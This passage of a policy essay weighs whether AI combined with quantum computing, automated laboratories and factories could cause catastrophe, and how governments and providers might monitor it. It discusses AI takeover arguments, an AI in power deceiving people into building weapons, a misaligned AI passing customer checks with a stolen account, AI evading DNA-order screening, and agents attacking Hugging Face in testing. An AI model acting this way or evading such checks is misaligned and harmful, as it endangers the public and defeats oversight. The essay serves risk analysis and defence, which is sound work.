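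The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, replied that the method would matter little once humanity had lost control. An AI in power could order some people to make weapons, perhaps under a false pretext, and could take as long as it liked. This is a reasonable criticism of judging the danger by three particular methods, but it assumes the AI already has power over humanity, and much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could get that far. The argument also makes the quantum computer even less important, since an AI that could command people could use all the laboratories and factories they run.

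### Stories as illustrations

Writers who expect an AI takeover often say that a specific story is only an example of what a superhuman planner might find. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare humanity to a person playing chess against a strong program. The person can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but can be confident that the program will win. Finding a flaw in one suggested sequence of moves is no reason to expect a draw.

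The survey that Martin used supports part of this argument. It asked researchers to assign probabilities to five kinds of AI catastrophe, and the median researcher gave 20 per cent to "other" scenarios. So the researchers doubted that they had thought of everything. Their median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

An obvious objection is that this makes the claim untestable. If critics show that diamond-like machines are impractical, its defenders can switch to pandemics, then to quantum chemistry, and finally to something no one has imagined. Examples cannot support a claim if their failure would not weaken it. Someone who uses the combined scenario only as an illustration therefore cannot also cite its details as evidence that quantum computers are dangerous.

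The general claim still depends on testable assumptions. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and they start with equal pieces. With a large enough handicap, even the best chess program loses to a competent human. An AI without hands, factories or reliable knowledge of how a new material behaves would also start with a handicap. Researchers can try to measure it by counting the experiments an AI needs to develop a harmless product that nobody has made before, and comparing that number with what human experts need. A rapid fall in the number as models improve would strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, while little change would mean that the need for physical experiments limits even very intelligent systems.

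The combined scenario assumes that a quantum computer will solve an important design problem before any other method does, which quantum chemists can test. If they keep finding good answers with classical computers, the scenario becomes less likely, although an AI takeover by some other route might not.

### Who holds which view

The main public disagreement is about AI, and most participants don't mention quantum computers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into misuse and loss of control. The *Science* article *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) covers both and notes that researchers do not agree on how to manage such risks.

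Specialists in quantum computing and in manufacturing have mostly studied narrower questions, such as how many qubits a calculation needs or whether a robot has made the right powder. Their findings are essential for judging the second and fourth premises but are not opinions on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Who | Field | Position | Role of a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | AI | Significant losses of control are already happening, so far in cyberspace, and could easily spread to financial markets | None mentioned |
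| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | AI safety | More than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | None mentioned |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI risk | A superintelligent AI would defeat humanity by some route | Not needed |
| Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade | Computer security | Doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" | None mentioned |
| Michael Vermeer of RAND | Physical science and security policy | Extinction by AI is very hard but not impossible | Not among the four capabilities |
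| Schiffer | Wrote in a philosophy faculty | Better simulation could amplify existential risk | Central |
| Lee, Chan and colleagues | Quantum chemistry | Nobody has shown an exponential advantage across chemistry | Their subject, without a view on AI catastrophe |
| Szymanski and colleagues, and their critics | Materials science and laboratory automation | Robots can run the whole cycle, but automated identification of products is disputed | Not used |
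| Davidson, Hadshar and Binder | Forecasting and economic growth | Full automation could make industry grow explosively | Not needed |

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that covers every way AI might kill everyone, so it can't serve as an estimate for the combined scenario, which is only one of those ways. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. His job gives him direct knowledge of AI systems but no special authority on how many physical qubits a chemical calculation needs.

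People who agree that extinction is possible still disagree about policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an international halt to dangerous advances in AI that would leave current, safe applications available. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at MIRI, the institute that Soares leads. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people value the benefits of AI, but he supports safety research, better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

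A July 2025 article from Brookings, a US think tank, argued that more urgent harms from AI should take priority. It relied partly on signs that language models had stopped improving quickly, and the agents of 2026 have made that evidence obsolete. But the argument about priorities doesn't depend on slow progress. Work on controlling AI agents would reduce harms that are already happening and make the first premise less likely to come true, whatever quantum computers can eventually do.

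## What could be monitored, and at what cost

Someone can think the combined scenario very unlikely and still think it worth monitoring. To call it worth monitoring is to claim that information about its progress would be cheap compared with the harm it might help to prevent. A simple model of the value of one year's monitoring is

value = *p* × *d* × *a* × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that such a harm begins to develop that year without anyone else noticing in time, *d* is the chance that the monitors notice it, *a* is the chance that their warning leads people to prevent it, and *L* is the loss they would prevent. Suppose that *p* is one in a million, *d* is 50 per cent, *a* is 20 per cent and *L* is 10 trillion dollars. A year's monitoring is then worth *pdaL*, or a million dollars, which is enough to pay several specialists. If *p* is one in 100 million, the monitoring is worth 10,000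 dollars, or two or three weeks of one specialist's time.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows *p* to within a factor of 100. With a large enough *L*, the same arithmetic could justify watching for almost any imaginable catastrophe, so monitoring also has to compare well with other uses of the money. Monitoring is worth nothing if nobody would act on a warning, because *a* would then be zero.

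### The Collingridge dilemma

Warnings are easiest to act on while a technology is new. But David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people at first know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

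The technologies in the combined scenario are at different stages of this process. Quantum computers are few and expensive, and many users rent time on them, so a government could regulate them fairly easily, but nobody knows which calculations will matter. A regulator in 2017 might reasonably have singled out calculations on molecules like FeMoco, which ordinary computers now seem able to do. The uses of 3D printers are well understood, but so many people own one that controlling them would be very difficult. AI is in between, since a few companies make the most capable models, but anyone can download weaker ones and nobody can recall the copies.

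Schiffer cites the dilemma to support his call for early research, but Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge also recommended keeping several technical options open, making technology less sensitive to error, and managing how entrenched it becomes. By these standards, renting out quantum computers is safer than selling them, because a provider can withdraw a customer's access but cannot easily take back a machine it has sold. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not consider it insurmountable.

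Monitoring supplies some of the missing knowledge while restricting people very little. *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* (2025) suggests that preparing for possible developments is more efficient than regulating early. *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) warns that strict early rules could slow innovation, and proposes a regional committee to monitor and benchmark quantum technology. The committee would be meant to prevent poor research, but its measurements could also help people looking for dangers.

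*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) argues that quantum physics, in which uncertainty is fundamental, has special lessons for flexible regulation. Flexible rules are sensible, but the analogy is weak. Huizing Lemstra and Propp (2026) point out in *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* that better information can reduce uncertainty about a technology, whereas the uncertainty principle limits what any measurement can reveal about a particle.

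### Who could see what

Nobody can observe all five premises. Each has a mostly different set of organisations that could notice progress on it, and few of these organisations have a reason to share what they find.

| Premise | Who could observe it | What they could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI is put to harmful use | AI developers and security firms | Agents' actions and unusual account activity | Models that people run on their own computers |
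| Only a quantum computer gives the result | Quantum cloud providers and computational chemists | Who rents a machine, for how long, and often the program | A government's own machine, or a disguised calculation |
| The result leads to a workable design | Remote laboratories | Repeated tests of an unfamiliar product | Tests in a private laboratory |
| Machines produce it with few people | Equipment makers, suppliers and inspectors | Orders, deliveries and maintenance visits | Second-hand equipment, or orders divided among suppliers |
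| Deployment outruns defences | Governments, hospitals and public-health laboratories | Unexplained illness or damage | Harm that spreads before anyone analyses a sample |

Quantum cloud providers may lose part of their view. Blind quantum computation is a technique that lets a customer use a provider's quantum computer without revealing the data or the program. In the best-known version, the customer sends the provider single qubits, each set to a random angle *θ* that only the customer knows. The provider entangles the qubits and measures each one at an angle *δ* that the customer specifies:

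*δ* = *φ* + *θ* + π*r*.

The calculation requires the angle *φ*, and *r* is randomly 0 or 1. The provider cannot learn anything about *φ* from *δ* because *θ* is random, and cannot learn the answer from the measurement results because *r* is random. The provider can still see who the customer is and roughly how large the calculation is.

Huizing Lemstra and Propp value this technique because it protects users from powerful infrastructure companies, but it would also protect someone designing a weapon. Providers could refuse to offer it, or offer it only to customers they had vetted, but then many legitimate users would lose some privacy. Experimenters have shown the technique only on a small scale, so there is still time to decide whether to restrict it.

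### Four indicators

Monitors need to know in advance what evidence would change their minds. The four indicators below are a synthesis of the evidence on the five premises. They are not an official standard, and their exact thresholds are a matter of judgement.

1. A quantum calculation changes a practical design, and classical methods cannot match it. To meet this threshold, an organisation has to alter a real product because of the result, experiments have to confirm the prediction, and independent specialists have to fail to get an equally good answer from ordinary computers within a year. The delay allows for the way classical methods have caught up with earlier quantum claims.

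2. A laboratory completes new work for six months without human repair. People may deliver supplies, but they may not fix the machines, even remotely. The work has to include products that the laboratory's engineers did not plan for, and outside specialists have to confirm what they are. The A-Lab ran for 17 days, and chemists disputed its results for more than two years.

3. A factory makes most of its own replacement machines. It has to produce more than half of their value over a year, not counting parts it buys. Value is a better measure than weight, because a factory could make all its heavy steel frames and still depend on other companies for every motor and chip.

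4. AI agents have standing authority to order physical production. The agent has to decide what to have made, choose an outside manufacturer or laboratory, and pay for the work without a person approving each order. Software that reorders the same screws when they run low does not count.

No published evidence shows that any quantum calculation, laboratory or factory has met its threshold. The threshold for agents may be the first to be crossed, because it depends mainly on a decision, and a company could cross it without any technical advance.

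Companies will probably announce a quantum result or a self-maintaining laboratory as soon as they can, and often prematurely. These indicators are therefore cheap to follow but need independent confirmation. Giving an agent a purchasing account is less newsworthy, so monitors would need manufacturers and laboratories to report how many of their orders come from agents. A government could hide progress on all four indicators.

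Each indicator should also have a response agreed in advance. If a quantum calculation passed the test, for example, providers could start checking customers who wanted to do chemistry. If agents gained standing authority to order products, laboratories could require a named person to approve unusual requests. Since the premises may come true together, crossing one threshold would be a reason to check the others more often.

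### AI developers' thresholds

AI developers already look for some warning signs in their own models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI broadly agreed that the main dangers were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

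OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, gives an idea of how such thresholds work. It has two levels, High and Critical:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people |
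| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

The Critical level for biology and chemistry covers much of the combined scenario, including automated production. Its omission of quantum computers does not matter, because the danger is the same wherever the design comes from.

The larger gap is that a company usually assesses its own model, while the scenario depends on what people or other programs later connect to it. A model that is safe on its own might be dangerous with an account at a remote laboratory. Raman and colleagues recommend testing how capabilities and models interact, and measuring any increase in risk against a suitable baseline. Thresholds that govern a model's release also do little to prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies wrote these thresholds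 and can change them, so an outside monitor would have to keep checking for changes.

### Export controls

Export controls let governments block sales and also learn about them, because a company applying for a licence must describe the product and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024) introduced US controls on quantum computers and some 3D printers. It also covers cooling systems, electronics and specially purified materials used to build quantum computers.

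The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for quantum computers with at least 34 working, connected qubits and a low enough error rate. Larger machines need a licence even at higher error rates, because they have more qubits to spare for reducing errors. An ordinary server can simulate 34 perfect qubits, since storing their 2³⁴ amplitudes takes about 275 gigabytes. The threshold is therefore far below the size at which a quantum computer could help to design anything dangerous. The Bureau chose it as a sign of advanced engineering. In Collingridge's terms, this is early control, when regulators have plenty of leverage but know little about the eventual harm.

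The US government normally approves licences for a group of close partners and refuses them for countries such as China. It decides other cases individually, and sales need no separate licence if the buyer's country has adopted equivalent controls. The new entry for 3D printers covers only advanced metal-printing equipment, which has military uses in aircraft and missiles. The rule added no entry for self-driving laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected some errors in the rule in December 2024.

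These controls apply when somebody exports a machine or the knowledge needed to build one, but the combined scenario mostly involves renting. The United States had the same problem with AI chips, because foreign users could use their computing power remotely, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A new rule to address this took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a company from China or certain other countries more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

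Suppliers also have to find out whether data centres check their customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists AI chips and related products, but not quantum computers, among the items covered. The rule also formally abolished an earlier control on exporting AI model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The government had already said it would not enforce that control.

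Extending the remote-access rule to quantum computers would be simple, but as an export control it would cover only customers based abroad. It would not apply to an American extremist group that rented an American quantum computer, or to an AI system that did so from an American data centre.

### Screening customers and orders

Providers can check customers based anywhere. In the Microsoft paper *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing*, Troyer, Benjamin and Gevorkian (2024) propose three kinds of check. A provider could review the programs that customers want to run, much as antivirus software examines files. It could offer access only through a chemistry application, so that nobody could use the machine to break codes. It could also adopt "know your customer" procedures, as banks do, to establish who the users are and what they want.

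Reviewing programs would probably work best against code-breaking, because Shor's algorithm has a recognisable structure. It would work less well in chemistry, where a harmless project and a harmful one may need the same calculation. Troyer and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also want checks on the customer. But those checks identify whoever holds the account, so a misaligned AI using its employer's account, or a stolen one, might pass.

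Troyer and colleagues want to call these measures "responsible computing" rather than "responsible quantum computing". They argue that AI and supercomputers already create risks in chemistry, and that one set of controls could start with them and extend to quantum computers later. This is a good argument, because a customer check that works for AI chemistry would be ready if quantum chemistry ever became useful. For code-breaking, the main risk specific to quantum computers, the remedy is to switch to post-quantum encryption now. They also point out that Microsoft published principles for responsible AI in 2018, years before it put GPT-3 in its products. This shows that a company can prepare early, but it doesn't show that the principles prevented any harm.

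Laboratories and suppliers can screen both customers and their orders. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of known hazards. These lists are least useful against a new design, which is what the combined scenario involves. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could alter known hazards enough to get some of them past screening software, and they helped suppliers fix most of this weakness. No comparable list could cover every material, machine part or chemical service that somebody might misuse.

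### What monitoring would cost

Most warnings would be false alarms because harmful orders are so rare. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 orders a year, one of which is harmful, and its software flags 95 per cent of harmful orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 1,000 harmless orders, so fewer than one flagged order in 1,000 will be harmful. Checking them would take one employee about six months, at an hour each. A large company could afford this, but its staff might stop taking the warnings seriously after the first few hundred false alarms.

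Restrictions can also slow research. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with some foreign nationals inside the country as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that more than half of US degrees in quantum information science go to temporary residents. It concluded that requiring licences for researchers from restricted countries would be "devastating to the continued progress" of the field, so it gave general permission and asked employers for annual reports instead. *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) describes the resulting disclosures about foreign nationals. These reports add paperwork and might make some employers less willing to hire these researchers.

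Screening could also concentrate access among a few providers. A large cloud company can spread the cost of checking customers across its business, while a small competitor or a university might give up providing access. Huizing Lemstra and Propp warn that when access depends on a few providers, their decisions about prices and allocation can reinforce existing inequalities. Troyer and colleagues want to broaden access, and note that the United States, Europe and China account for about 82 per cent of national funding for quantum programmes. Broad access is hard to combine with strict checks. A researcher in a poor country may have no well-known institution to vouch for her, and may therefore look more suspicious than a well-funded group with bad intentions.

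The most serious drawback of monitoring may be the attention it takes from other problems. Raman and colleagues argue that focusing on specialised and sometimes futuristic capabilities can distract from the harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. This objection is stronger for the combined scenario, which also depends on a quantum computer that nobody has built. The people best qualified to monitor it are specialists in AI security, pandemics and laboratory safety, and most of them already work on more likely dangers.

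### One watch or several

The best argument for having a permanent group monitor the combined scenario is that each specialist sees only one part of it. A laboratory manager may notice that AI agents have begun to order laboratory work, for example, but not know that a quantum calculation has just beaten every classical method. Very capable AI could also speed up all the technologies at once, leaving little time to organise a response. A permanent group could keep in touch with each field and notice when several indicators changed at once.

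The first argument for covering the components separately is that each matters on its own. Order screening, disease surveillance and better control of AI agents would be useful even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer. Huizing Lemstra and Propp conclude that the problems of governing quantum technology are not necessarily unique to it, and Troyer and colleagues want common controls for all powerful computing. A dedicated group would also have an interest in finding its own subject important.

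On present evidence, separate coverage is the better choice, because most of the danger does not need a quantum computer and a specialised office would spend years with almost nothing to report. Separate coverage would still leave nobody responsible for comparing the indicators. An existing body, such as a national AI security institute, could ask a quantum chemist, a laboratory engineer, a manufacturing specialist and an AI security researcher once a year whether any threshold had been crossed. If each spent three days at 800 dollars a day, the review would cost 9,600 dollars. That is roughly what a year's monitoring was worth at odds of one in 100 million, although the reviewers would notice less in so short a time. If a threshold had been crossed, the same four people could recommend whether to start a permanent watch.
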